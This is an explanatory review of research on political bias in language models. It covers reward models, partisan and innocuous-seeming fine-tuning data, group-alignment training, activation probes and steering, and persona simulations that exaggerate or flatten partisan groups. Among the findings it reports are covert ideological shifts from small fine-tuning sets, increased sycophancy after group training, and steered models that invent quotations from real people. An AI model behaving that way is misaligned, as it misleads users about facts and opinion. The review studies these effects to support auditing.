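In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three open reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

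People's preferences had shaped those reward models, so a lean was not very surprising. The researchers next trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three datasets of factual questions and claims (TruthfulQA, FEVER and SciQ) and a set of simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. Before training, they removed the political material, which made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the rest. These models still favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and larger models usually leaned further left.

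The breakdown by topic doesn't fit well with one possible explanation, that the left-leaning statements were more often true. The truth-trained models preferred left-leaning statements most strongly on labour unions, where facts settle few disagreements, and much less strongly on climate change, where facts settle many more. On taxes and the death penalty, the models preferred the right-leaning statements. Fulay and colleagues also considered whether wording could explain the lean. For instance, a model could confuse false statements with right-leaning ones if both used more negatives. A crude model that looked only at short runs of words reproduced the lean for the machine-written facts but not for the other three datasets. The cause remains unknown. Screening training data for political content may not prevent such a lean, since this data contained almost none.

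### Small one-sided datasets

Fine-tuning needs far less text than pretraining. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, both since replaced, on about 1,000 partisan answers to questions on a single topic. This also shifted the models' free-text answers on other topics. For example, training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race made its answers about science strongly right-leaning.

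Training on as few as 100 examples moved Llama 2 firmly on two of the three other topics tested. Partisan answers also had a marked effect when they made up only about 2% of the training data. GPT-3.5 moved further than Llama 2, and shifts to the right were generally larger than shifts to the left. The scale partly explains the larger shifts to the right, since a model that starts at −0.8 can move 1.8 points right but only 0.2 points left.

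GPT-4 both wrote the partisan answers and graded the results, so the fine-tuned models may have learned phrases that GPT-4 associates with each side. Chen and colleagues checked this with the Political Compass Test and with Claude 3 Sonnet as grader, and found shifts in the same directions.

Later work has mostly confirmed the spread across topics. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found it in four Llama and Qwen models, though they reused the same training data. They also looked for the cause in the models' neurons, the small units that make up each layer. They compared left-trained and right-trained versions of a model to find the neurons whose activity differed most. About 4.35% of all neurons were in this group for every topic, and only 0.65% were specific to one topic. When they copied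 the activity of the shared neurons from a right-trained model into the original model, its answers moved right on all topics. Freezing those neurons during fine-tuning reduced the unwanted spread by only about 20%, so most of it must have other causes.

Training on text that isn't openly partisan can also shift a model's political answers. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, factually defensible answers about economics that passed OpenAI's moderation checks. On a scale from 0 to 1, right-leaning economics moved answers on other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, 0.19 to the right on average, and left-leaning economics moved them 0.17 to the left. Fifty workplace-advice answers that emphasized diversity produced a leftward shift of 0.15. When asked leading questions, some of the models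 endorsed claims about race and intelligence or defended political violence.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the measure. Training on the same economics data moved Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model from Google, by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When Graham and colleagues gave the altered GPT-4.1 models the survey questions in OpinionQA, a partisan score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. A developer who relied on a multiple-choice survey would have noticed little, even though the models' free-text answers had changed a good deal.

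They also compared fine-tuning with in-context examples. On economics, examples in the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects, they usually moved the model in the same direction but much less far. The comparison is somewhat uneven because each prompt held five examples, while fine-tuning used all 200. Still, the results suggest that prompting can show which way a dataset will push a model without training it, though the shift will tend to be smaller than with fine-tuning.

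Training a model to favor something associated with a political group does not always shift its politics. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one version of Qwen 2.5 32B to support teams from the American coasts and another to support teams from the South. Its author expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. On nine questions fixed in advance, neither did so clearly, although both occasionally gave radical answers. Mixing general assistant data into the training can also weaken the shift that partisan text produces. When Graham and colleagues added an equal amount of such data, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift, and the right-leaning one remained clearly shifted in only two of ten subject areas.

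### Training a model to match a group

In most of these experiments, a language model wrote the text meant to represent each side's views. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead used people's answers to Pew surveys. They sorted the respondents in OpinionQA into 13 groups by politics, gender, education, income and marital status. They then tried to make four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5) match each group, using three methods, for a total of 156 combinations of group, model and method.

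The training data were preference pairs. An OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, rewrote each survey question as a casual message from a user and wrote replies arguing for each option. For a given group, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer, and the rejected reply argued for any other. One question asked whether there was too much or too little emphasis on encouraging girls. The most common answer was "too little" among Democrats and "about right" among Republicans, so a reply preferred in the Democratic data could be rejected in the Republican data. The researchers dropped questions that had the same most common answer in every group being compared. Democrats and Republicans each got 28,170 pairs on the same 939 questions, and groups within each of the other categories also got equal numbers of pairs.

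The lightest of the three methods was a one-line prompt. It told the model which group the user belonged to, instead of telling it to answer as a member, so it is not a persona prompt in the usual sense and says little about how well those work. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to produce the preferred replies and ignored the rejected ones. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, used both. For a preferred reply c and a rejected reply r, DPO reduces

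loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))]).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, π₀ is the probability that the original model gives the same reply, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training makes the preferred reply more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the original model.

Zhao and colleagues then tested each model on 265 questions held back from training and recorded how often the model's most probable reply supported the group's most common answer. The table shows their figures for the two parties, averaged over the four models.

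| Method | Match with Democrats | Match with Republicans | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 34.9% | 5.6 |
| One-line prompt | 41.6% | 38.2% | 3.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.0% | 39.1% | 6.8 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 41.7% | 11.7 |

DPO improved the models' match with both parties, but the match with Democrats improved more in all four models, and the gap between the two doubled. After more than 28,000 training pairs, the models matched Republicans about as well as they had matched Democrats before training. The prompt had a smaller effect but narrowed the gap, so steering doesn't necessarily widen it.

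Before DPO, the models matched men's views slightly better than women's. DPO improved the match with women about three times as much as the match with men, so the models ended up matching women better. The match also improved more for people who had never married than for married people, but that difference was barely statistically significant. Differences by education and income could easily have been due to chance.

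A better match might only mean that a model had learned to give popular answers. To rule this out, the researchers looked at questions on which two groups in the same category had different most common answers. A model trained with DPO for a given group chose that group's answer 40.6% of the time. Models trained for a different group chose it 28.0% of the time, and untrained models 29.1%. If the models had learned only what is popular, both trained rates would have risen, so DPO taught them something specific to each group. The difference between the trained rates was 27 points for the two parties, more than twice the average. Overall, though, the trained models still missed their own group's answer on most of these questions.

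Zhao and colleagues warn that unequal gains are "not a fairness verdict". A group may be harder to match with the same amount of data because its answers are further from the model's original answers, or because its members agree less among themselves. To get equal results, a developer might have to train more for one party than the other, which someone could object to as unequal treatment. The researchers trained each model only once per group, so they can't say how much the gains would vary if they repeated the training.

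The training had side effects on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues measured these with trivia questions and with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. None of this material indicated which group the user belonged to, so the effects are separate from political sycophancy, in which a model adapts to the user's politics. After DPO, Democratic-trained models affirmed the posters more than the original models did, and Republican-trained models affirmed them less. On 13.1% of trivia questions, the Republican-trained models changed a correct answer to a wrong one after a user questioned it, compared with 10.1% for the Democratic-trained models.

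A model that has learned one party's views on work and family may affirm an author more because it judges a quarrel at work differently, rather than out of flattery, and the researchers accept this reading. They also caution against combining their seven measures into one score, because in 9 of the 52 models trained with DPO, the average hardly moved even though at least one measure changed by more than a standard deviation.

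### When a benchmark becomes the training target

Researchers have used OpinionQA for training, although Santurkar and colleagues warned against optimising for it. Chen and colleagues started from its questions to build their partisan dataset, and Zhao and colleagues built their preference pairs from its answers. When developers train a model on a benchmark, the model picks up any flaws in it, and testing on that benchmark can no longer reveal them because the answer key has the same flaws.

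Consider again the invented community that divides 60/25/15 over the minimum wage. If a model trains on the answers of individual members, its average loss is

−(0.60 log q₁ + 0.25 log q₂ + 0.15 log q₃),

where the q's are the probabilities it gives to the three positions. This is smallest when the q's are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, so the training rewards the model for learning how divided the community is. That fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning on individual human answers restores their variety. If the training data contains only the majority answer, the loss is −log q₁, which is smallest when q₁ is 1. The model then learns to express a unanimity that doesn't exist.

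Preference pairs built from majority answers have the same problem. A group that splits 51 to 49 produces the same kind of pairs as one that splits 95 to 5, because the majority's reply is always the preferred one. The DPO loss keeps falling as the model favors that reply more strongly, so nothing in the data makes the model stop at 51%. In practice, training ends before the model becomes certain, but the size of the majority doesn't affect how confident it ends up. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards disagreement within groups, and they do not claim to reproduce it.

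Their choice of questions may add to the exaggeration. They left out questions on which the groups agreed, which made efficient use of the training data, but a model could learn from such data that the two parties disagree about nearly everything. STEER-BENCH also selects for contrast, and a developer who trains a model on its silver labels also teaches the model GPT-4o's mistakes.

Using test scores to develop a model can do damage even if the model is never trained on the questions. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model and releases the one that does best on a majority-answer test. None of the versions was trained on the test's answers, but the choice still favours those that give the majority view every time. Using the score as a reward, as Zhang, McKeown and Muresan did with their majority-answer version of OpinionQA, favours the same behaviour at every step of training.

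Holding back some of the questions, as Zhao and colleagues did, shows whether a model has learned more than the items it trained on. It doesn't reveal errors that run through the whole benchmark, because the held-back questions come from the same source and have the same kind of answer key. To find those errors, a developer needs human reference data from another source, such as a new survey with different wording, and should keep it out of training. The new test also has to cover more than the subject of the training data. Fulay and colleagues trained models on factual benchmarks and found that they had a political lean, which no test of factual accuracy would have detected.

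### Finding partisanship inside a model

All the tests so far judge a model by its answers. With an open model, researchers can also examine the activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model reads a text. The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and uses the sum to predict some property of the text. The weights define a direction, and the further the activations lie along it, the more confident the prediction.

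In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) tested whether probes could detect party affiliation in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers with 4,096 activations each. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the model and trained a probe on each layer to predict the author's party. Probes on the earliest layers did little better than guessing, but by layer 14 they worked well, and the layer 18 probe reached an AUC of 0.945. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen Republican tweet a more Republican score than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so guessing would give 0.5. On tweets left out of its training, the layer 18 probe had an AUC of 0.935.

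When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet came from, it was right 64.4% of the time. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, but an AUC of 0.945 would correspond to roughly 85% accuracy if the scores for each party followed a bell curve. The model's activations therefore contain more information about party than its answers do.

A successful probe proves only that a simple weighted sum can extract this information from the model. It doesn't prove that the model uses the information when it writes, or that it favours either party. A neutral model that represented politics accurately would also need to distinguish Republican from Democratic language. The probe may also rely on things other than ideology. Tam doesn't describe keeping all of a politician's tweets in the same part of the data split, so the probe could have learned to recognise some individuals. In a further analysis,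 one of the strongest Republican signals was criticism of the administration, which depends partly on who is in office.

Tam changed the activations at layer 18 while the model completed 150 prompts, to test whether the direction affects what the model writes. Pushing them left or right sometimes reversed the answer. "Medicare for All would" led to praise for a more equitable system after a push to the left and to "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right. Answers to some prompts without obvious political content changed too. When asked where in the US to move, the model suggested Austin and Portland after one push and Oklahoma City and Omaha after the other. Its advice on home energy stayed much the same. The model also invented quotations and attributed them to real people, usually people on the side it had been pushed toward.

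These experiments are better evidence than the probe alone that the direction influences the model's writing. But Tam publishes examples rather than a count of how often the answers changed as expected, and two of the five main examples don't follow the pattern. Both pushes produced opposition to repealing Obamacare. On enlarging the Supreme Court, the leftward push produced a warning about a threat to democracy, while the rightward push defended enlargement as constitutional but also called it a power grab by Trump. A comparison with pushes in random directions would have shown how much of the change came from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

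Removing the direction did not make the model neutral. It then responded to the prompt about Bernie Sanders with a plain description of his career, but still gave a conservative answer to "Medicare for All would" and a liberal one to "Repealing Obamacare would." Tam offers three explanations, which could all be true. The lean may be spread throughout the weights. Partisanship may occupy several directions, of which the probe found only the main one. Later layers may also rebuild what the intervention removed at layer 18. Developers therefore can't rely on deleting one direction to remove political bias.

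Other models have a similar structure. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) probed a different part of three open models, the attention heads, which combine information from different words in a text. In all three, similar political perspectives lay closer together. This makes it unlikely that Tam's result is a quirk of one model or one set of tweets, but it doesn't show how much such directions affect a model's decisions. Tianyi Zhang set out to test that in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* by steering a model along those directions in three political tasks. A single left–right axis can also mix up separate ideas, as Hu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*. For example, someone may hold left-wing views on taxes and right-wing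 views on religion.

*Persona Perspectives* (2026) compared how models represent 10,000 common English words when prompted to take a liberal or a conservative perspective. It found that the prompt reorganises those representations, with a consistent pattern appearing in the second half of the layers. A direction found without a persona prompt may therefore mean something different with one.

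## How prompting a model to speak for a group distorts the group's views

A persona prompt gives a model little more than a group's name, so the model's answers may be more extreme than the group's own. Researchers can measure the difference by having a model imitate particular people and comparing its output with those people's real words.

### Simulated voters on X

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,186 users of X (formerly Twitter) who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. Six models, a larger and a smaller one each from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, wrote replies to the same posts that the real users had answered. All six models are now out of date.

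Each model simulated users' replies under two conditions. In the first, the prompt gave only the user's political leaning, as a number from −1 (left) to 1 (right), with a short explanation of the scale. In the second, it gave the user's name, profile and 30 past tweets, but no stated leaning. A separate program then labelled every real and simulated reply as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

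When the larger DeepSeek model imitated Republican users from the number alone, about 45% of its replies were pro-Republican. Adding past tweets raised that share to 95%, but it also made the model much worse at imitating neutral users, for whom the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

Most of the lost neutral replies became pro-Democratic. The real users wrote 782 pro-Democratic, 1,877 neutral and 1,234 pro-Republican replies. The DeepSeek model, given those users' past tweets, wrote 2,468 pro-Democratic, 293 neutral and 1,130 pro-Republican replies. The larger Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote more neutral replies than DeepSeek (1,407), but twice as many pro-Democratic replies as the real users and about a third fewer pro-Republican ones. So a simulation can both exaggerate how partisan individuals are and shift the balance of the whole conversation.

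Nudo and colleagues summarise how well replies fit a user's politics with a consistency score. Each user has a class C, which is −1 for Democrats, 0 for neutral users and 1 for Republicans, and each reply has a label s on the same scale. Then

loss = |C − s| / 2, and consistency = 1 − average loss.

For a Republican user, a pro-Republican reply has a loss of 0, a neutral one 0.5 and a pro-Democratic one 1. Consistency is 1 minus the average loss. A higher score is not always better, because real people don't talk like partisans all the time. A user whose posts are 40% pro-Republican and 60% neutral is classed as Republican, but the user's own consistency is only 0.7 (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5). A model that writes a pro-Republican reply every time scores 1 but misrepresents this user. The score is also lenient on errors about neutral users. A reply can be at most one step from neutral, a loss of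 0.5, so consistency can't fall below 0.5 even if every reply is partisan.

When given only the number, most models made Republicans less consistent than the real ones, while results for Democrats varied by model. When given past tweets, most models made users from both parties more consistent than the real ones. Nudo and colleagues conclude that the models caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, but their counts only partly support this. The larger DeepSeek model put emojis in 64% of its pro-Republican replies, compared with 5% of real ones, and in 66% of its pro-Democratic replies, compared with 13% of real ones. It therefore exaggerated emoji use more for Republicans, but it exaggerated hashtag use more for Democrats (71% compared with 4%) than for Republicans (60% compared with 5%).

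Past tweets also made the models' replies more toxic. A standard toxicity detector flagged about 5% of the real replies. The models rarely wrote toxic replies when they had only the number, but they did so more often when they had past tweets, and both Google models exceeded the human rate. Most models' replies were also more toxic than the typical tweet in the prompt, and the smaller Google model's replies were often at least as toxic as the most toxic of the 30 tweets.

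Two features of the experiment probably widened the gap between the conditions. A leaning of "−0.64" is an odd thing to tell a model, and the smaller DeepSeek model once responded by describing how someone might build a simulation from the number. Some of the improvement with past tweets may therefore have come from a clearer prompt. The tweets also came from a collection about the election, so the models saw only each user's political tweets. A user who posts mainly about gardening would have looked like someone who posts only about partisan politics.

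### Caricature and flattening

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) propose a way to measure caricature without comparing a model's output to real users. They define a caricature as a portrayal that makes a group recognisable by exaggerating what sets it apart. They had GPT-4 write 100 comments for each pair of persona and topic, and first checked whether a simple program could tell these comments from ones GPT-4 wrote as an unspecified "person". If the program couldn't, they didn't count the portrayal as a caricature.

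They then measured exaggeration. GPT-4 also wrote comments on the topic with no persona, and comments by the persona with no topic. The researchers converted all the text to numbers and placed it on a line between these two extremes. If t is the position of the topic-only comments, p the position of the persona-only comments and x the position of the persona's comments on the topic,

exaggeration = (x − t) / (p − t).

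A score of 0 means the persona discusses the topic as anyone would, and a score of 1 means its comments are no more about the topic than if it had been given no topic.

The conservative, nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were among the five most exaggerated of the 15 in both an online-forum setting and an interview setting. Broad subjects such as health produced more exaggeration than specific questions, and uncontroversial subjects produced more than controversial ones. This second difference was largest for the liberal and conservative personas. A test that asks only about contested policies would therefore miss the topics on which GPT-4 exaggerated those two personas most.

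Because this method compares GPT-4 only with itself, it can't show how much the comments differed from what real conservatives would write. It can also miss stereotypes. When GPT-4 was asked for a woman's comment on no particular topic, it wrote one praising a new vacuum cleaner, yet the "woman" persona had one of the lower exaggeration scores.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared models with 3,200 human participants, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then prompted four models from mid-2023, including GPT-4, with the same identities and checked which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more.

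For several groups, the models sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. The researchers made 48 comparisons per group on questions where identity was relevant, such as one about immigration. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 32 comparisons for nonbinary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

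Wang and colleagues trace this distortion to the training text. Web pages rarely state who wrote them, so when a group's name appears, the author may well be an outsider. They did not test political parties, but the same problem could easily arise there, since Democrats and Republicans write a great deal about each other.

They also found flattening: a model's answers for a group vary less than the members' own answers. They blame the standard training objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to likely text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on individual answers does best by this objective when it reproduces the real split, as the minimum-wage example showed. Post-training is a more plausible cause, because it trains a model to favor one good answer. Santurkar and colleagues found the narrowest answers in models trained with human feedback.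 Increasing the randomness of the models' output reduced the flattening but did not remove it.

### Which statements make a persona extreme

Many researchers try to avoid stereotypes by building each persona from a real person's survey answers. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, did this with the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Each persona listed the respondent's age, job, religion, ideology, party and vote, along with what the respondent loved or hated. A rating of 90 or more out of 100 for the Democrats or the National Rifle Association became "You love" them, and a rating of 10 or less became "You hate" them.

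The personas then rated both parties on the same 100-point scale. The gap between their ratings of their own party and the other party was 15 points wider than in the survey, even though the researchers had built the personas partly from the survey ratings. The main results come from GPT-4o-mini, and three other models, including the newer GPT-5.4-mini, gave similar results.

The researchers next removed the political statements in stages, but no version of the persona matched every benchmark. Without the love and hate lists, the party ratings matched the survey, so a tester who checked only those ratings would have found the personas accurate. But these personas still credited their own party with nearly every good trait and the other party with nearly every bad one until the researchers also removed the statement of party membership. Removing both party and vote pushed the party ratings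 below the survey's. At that stage, 46% of Democratic personas said they would follow a member of the other party on social media, compared with 33% in a study of real Twitter users. For Republicans, the figures were 22% and 20%.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that personas exaggerate partisanship because the prompt makes every opinion salient. A survey records opinions even on subjects that the respondent never thinks about, and a persona prompt turns each one into an instruction that the model follows all the time. To test whether unrelated interests would dilute the politics, the researchers added "You love soccer" to half the personas and "You hate soccer" to the rest. Political polarisation did not change, so adding more hobbies to a persona is unlikely to make its politics less exaggerated.

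### Life stories in place of labels

The best evidence for richer personas comes from Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*. They tested whether a model could reproduce what partisans think of each other, including their misperceptions. Real Democrats and Republicans, for example, exaggerate how hostile the other side is, so a faithful simulation should too.

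Researchers had base models invent life stories for about 40,000 fictional people by answering open-ended interview questions. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or made no sense. The researchers then matched the stories to real survey respondents by age, party and other traits, put each matched story in a model's prompt, and asked the model the survey's questions.

One of the study's measures is the hostility gap, the difference between how a party's members and its opponents rate that party. Among people, the gap was 1.63 for ratings of Democrats and 1.61 for ratings of Republicans. Mistral Small, a base model, produced gaps of only 0.05 and 0.12 when its prompt gave demographic facts as questions and answers, so labels don't always produce exaggeration. With the long life stories, the gaps rose to 1.02 and 1.07, about two-thirds of the human figures.

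The spread of the model's answers also moved closer to that of people's answers. The Wasserstein distance between the two fell from 0.174 to 0.080 for Democrats and from 0.215 to 0.136 for Republicans. Kang and colleagues claim improvements of up to 87%, although the largest in their three main comparisons is 81%. Republican personas matched people less closely than Democratic personas did in most settings. Longer interviews helped. Rejecting inconsistent answers also helped, cutting the distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

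The researchers also tried an existing method in which GPT-4o reads a life story, writes expert-style notes on the person and then reasons about how that person would answer. Its hostility gap for Democrats was 1.26, closer to the human 1.63 than most of the base models came. But its effect size was far too large. Cohen's d, the usual measure of effect size, is

d = difference between two averages / standard deviation.

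The d of 2.21 for people implies a standard deviation of about 0.74, and the d of 3.63 for GPT-4o implies one of about 0.35. The simulated partisans' answers therefore varied about half as much as those of real partisans, and a researcher who trusted them would have concluded that partisan hostility was much more uniform than it is.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three recent models ordinary personas stating age, race, gender, education, party and ideology. The table compares the simulated public with real respondents to a survey on subjects such as climate, taxes and veterans' care. A value of 1 would mean that the two match.

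| Measure, relative to people | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable of the three models, did worst on every measure. The procedure may partly explain this, because GPT-6.1-Sol answered all the questions for a persona together and could keep its answers consistent, while the other two models answered each question separately. But in all three models' answers, party predicted people's opinions far better than it does in reality.

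Bang and colleagues also question why life stories seem to help. They asked each persona the same questions twice and compared the answers with those of people who had taken the survey twice, ten days apart. People moved to the other side of an issue in 8.1% of cases. Qwen personas did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases when they were given life stories, told to be diverse, or set to produce more random output.

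Unstable answers can make a simulated public look more realistic than it is. If a persona's answers mix a stable opinion with random noise, the correlation between two issues shrinks:

observed correlation = stable correlation × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities, the correlations between a first and second answer to the same question. Suppose that the personas' stable opinions on climate and taxes correlate at 0.6, twice the human figure of 0.3. If both reliabilities are 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.3, and the simulation appears perfect. The personas are still rigid partisans, but noise hides it. When Bang and colleagues forced the life-story personas on Qwen to answer about as consistently as people, their correlation error rose from 1.46 to 2.29. Two samples of real people differ by about 1.10.

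This doesn't refute Kang and colleagues, because Bang and colleagues tested shorter life stories, including those from the method the long interviews were meant to improve on. But noise can also widen a distribution that is too narrow, so better Wasserstein distances alone don't show that the long interviews created believable individuals. Asking those personas the same questions twice would help settle whether they did.

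Bang and colleagues had more success when they gave personas stable disagreements with their political group. For example, they told a liberal Democrat persona that its views on climate were somewhat more conservative than those of most people who shared its politics. They gave more of these disagreements to personas that rarely followed politics, since real voters show the same pattern. On Qwen, this brought the correlation error to 1.68, and the answers were nearly as reliable as people's. Results on GPT-6.1-Sol were mixed, and a simple instruction to be diverse did better in one of two comparisons. Because the researchers assigned the disagreements at random and adjusted the answers to fit survey totals, the method makes the personas more realistic as a group but doesn't make any one persona a better match for a real person.

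### Whether both sides are matched equally

A persona prompt might also work better for one political side than for the other. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested this in May 2026 on seven models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. They wrote 12 personas, with three strengths each of economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian. Every model answered 70 political questions ten times as each persona and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 responses.

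The choice of persona explained about 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% in scores on a scale from tradition to progress. The choice of model explained less than 3% of the variance in either score. These shares depend heavily on which personas the researchers chose, so they don't establish that the models are politically almost interchangeable.

If two models always differ by ten points, each is five points from their average, which contributes a variance of 25 (5²). If one mild persona moves both models five points left and another moves them five points right, the personas also contribute 25, so personas and models each explain half the total variance. If the personas are extreme and move both models 40 points instead, they contribute 1,600 (40²). Personas then explain 98% of the variance and models less than 2%, although the models still differ by ten points.

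Bućan and colleagues accept that personas explain a large share of the variance partly because they wrote the personas to cover the whole political range. They argue that the small share for models does not follow from this design, because a model whose answers stayed the same across personas would have raised it. All seven models did change their answers, but as the example shows, extreme personas also shrink the share due to any fixed difference between models. In an earlier audit that they cite, which kept the persona constant and varied the wording of the questionnaire, the model explained more than 90% of the variance. A more useful result from their own study is that 5% to 8% of the variance came from models responding differently to the same persona.

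The researchers compared the two sides by measuring displacement and proximity, with the far end of the scale as the target. They express proximity as a distance, so a lower number is better.

Suppose a model starts at 65 on a scale from 0 (far right) to 100 (far left). Steering it left takes it to 95, and steering it right takes it to 15. It seems easier to steer right by displacement, since it moves 50 points right and only 30 left. But it does better on the left by proximity, since it ends 5 points from the left target and 15 from the right one. The model started closer to the left end, so it had less room to move that way. Dividing displacement by the available room accounts for the starting point. The model covered 86% of the distance to the left end (30 of 35 points) and 77% of the distance to the right end (50 of 65).

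The real economic results followed this pattern. The most extreme right-wing persona moved the models an average of 52 points, compared with 38 for the most extreme left-wing persona. But the models ended closer to the left-wing target (7.9 points away) than to the right-wing one (11.5 points away). An auditor would therefore say that the models favour the right if they reported only how far the models moved, and the left if they reported only how close the models came to the target.

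Bućan and colleagues attribute the difference between directions to the models' starting positions, not to a greater tendency to follow one side's instructions. That explanation fits the results on economics but not those on authority and liberty. On the questionnaire's scale for government, where 100 is the most libertarian, the models started near the middle, at about 56. The authoritarian persona moved them to about 6, which is 89% of the way to that end, while the libertarian persona moved them to about 85, only 67% of the way to the other. The authoritarian persona therefore had the larger effect, both in points and as a share of the available distance. This doesn't prove a built-in preference, because the wording of the two personas may not have been equally forceful.

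Stronger wording in the prompt didn't always produce more extreme answers. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers when told to answer as a revolutionary leftist than when given the next milder persona. A tester who tries only one extreme prompt may therefore underestimate how extreme a model's answers can get.

Steering a model toward one opinion also changed its answers on other issues. A follow-up test used personas that combined an economic position with a position on government and didn't mention tradition or progress. The models' scores on tradition and progress still varied by 32 to 62 points, depending on the persona. In another set of prompts, all seven models ended further from the target when playing economically left-wing traditionalists or economically right-wing progressives than when playing more familiar combinations. The questionnaire may partly explain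 these results, since one answer can count toward more than one scale. But they fit the excessive correlations that Bang and colleagues found, and they suggest that persona prompts will work worst for the many voters who don't agree with one party on everything.

### Measuring the distance to real people

Hardly any group's views fall at the far end of a scale, so a model that gives extreme answers when speaking for a group will usually misrepresent it. A model that moves from 65 to 15 when asked to answer as a conservative has followed the instruction, but if most conservatives are at 35, it has gone 20 points too far. The shift shows only that the prompt had an effect, because a crude stereotype would also shift the answers, often further than an accurate description would.

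A better measure is the one that Wu and Bodhwani recommend, the gap to the group before steering minus the gap after it:

fidelity gain = D(P₀, H) − D(P₁, H),

where P₀ and P₁ are the model's spreads of answers before and after steering, H is the group's real spread and D is a measure of distance. A negative result means that steering pushed the model further from the group.

The table applies this to the model that started at 65, using average positions for simplicity. Suppose a survey finds that the left-wing group averages 80 and the right-wing group 35.

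| | Steered left | Steered right |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 30 | 50 |
| Distance to the end of the scale | 5 | 15 |
| Distance to the group before steering | 15 | 30 |
| Distance to the group after steering | 15 | 20 |
| Fidelity gain | 0 | 10 |

Steering left moved the model 30 points but brought it no closer to the left-wing group, because it went from 15 points short of the group to 15 points past it. Steering right brought the model closer to the right-wing group, but it still represents that group less accurately than the left-wing one. To tell whether the model matches both groups equally well, an auditor needs the distances after steering. The gains show only whether the prompt helped, and they tend to be larger for whichever group the model represented worse to begin with. The same check applies to training, where Zhao and colleagues found larger gains for Democrats than for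 Republicans.

An auditor should compare whole distributions, since a model can match a group's average while giving every member the same opinion. A common measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions. This measure can be low even when the model omits an opinion entirely. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70/20/10 over three answers and a model that splits 70/30/0. The total variation is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer chosen by 10% of the group.

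The test should include some questions on which the groups barely differ. Suppose 62% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support a policy, and the unsteered model supports it 61% of the time. An accurate persona prompt should leave that answer almost unchanged. If the model says yes 80% of the time as a Democrat and 40% as a Republican, it has turned a two-point difference into a 40-point one, and the fidelity gains are −17 and −19. The model has evidently learned that the parties disagree in general, but not what they think about this policy.

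STEER-BENCH and the dataset of Zhao and colleagues are poor sources of these control questions because both favour questions that divide the groups. An auditor also needs enough respondents to know that two groups are alike. If a survey has 500 people from each party, the margin of error for the difference between the parties is about six points, so when the measured gap is two points, the true gap could easily be zero or four.

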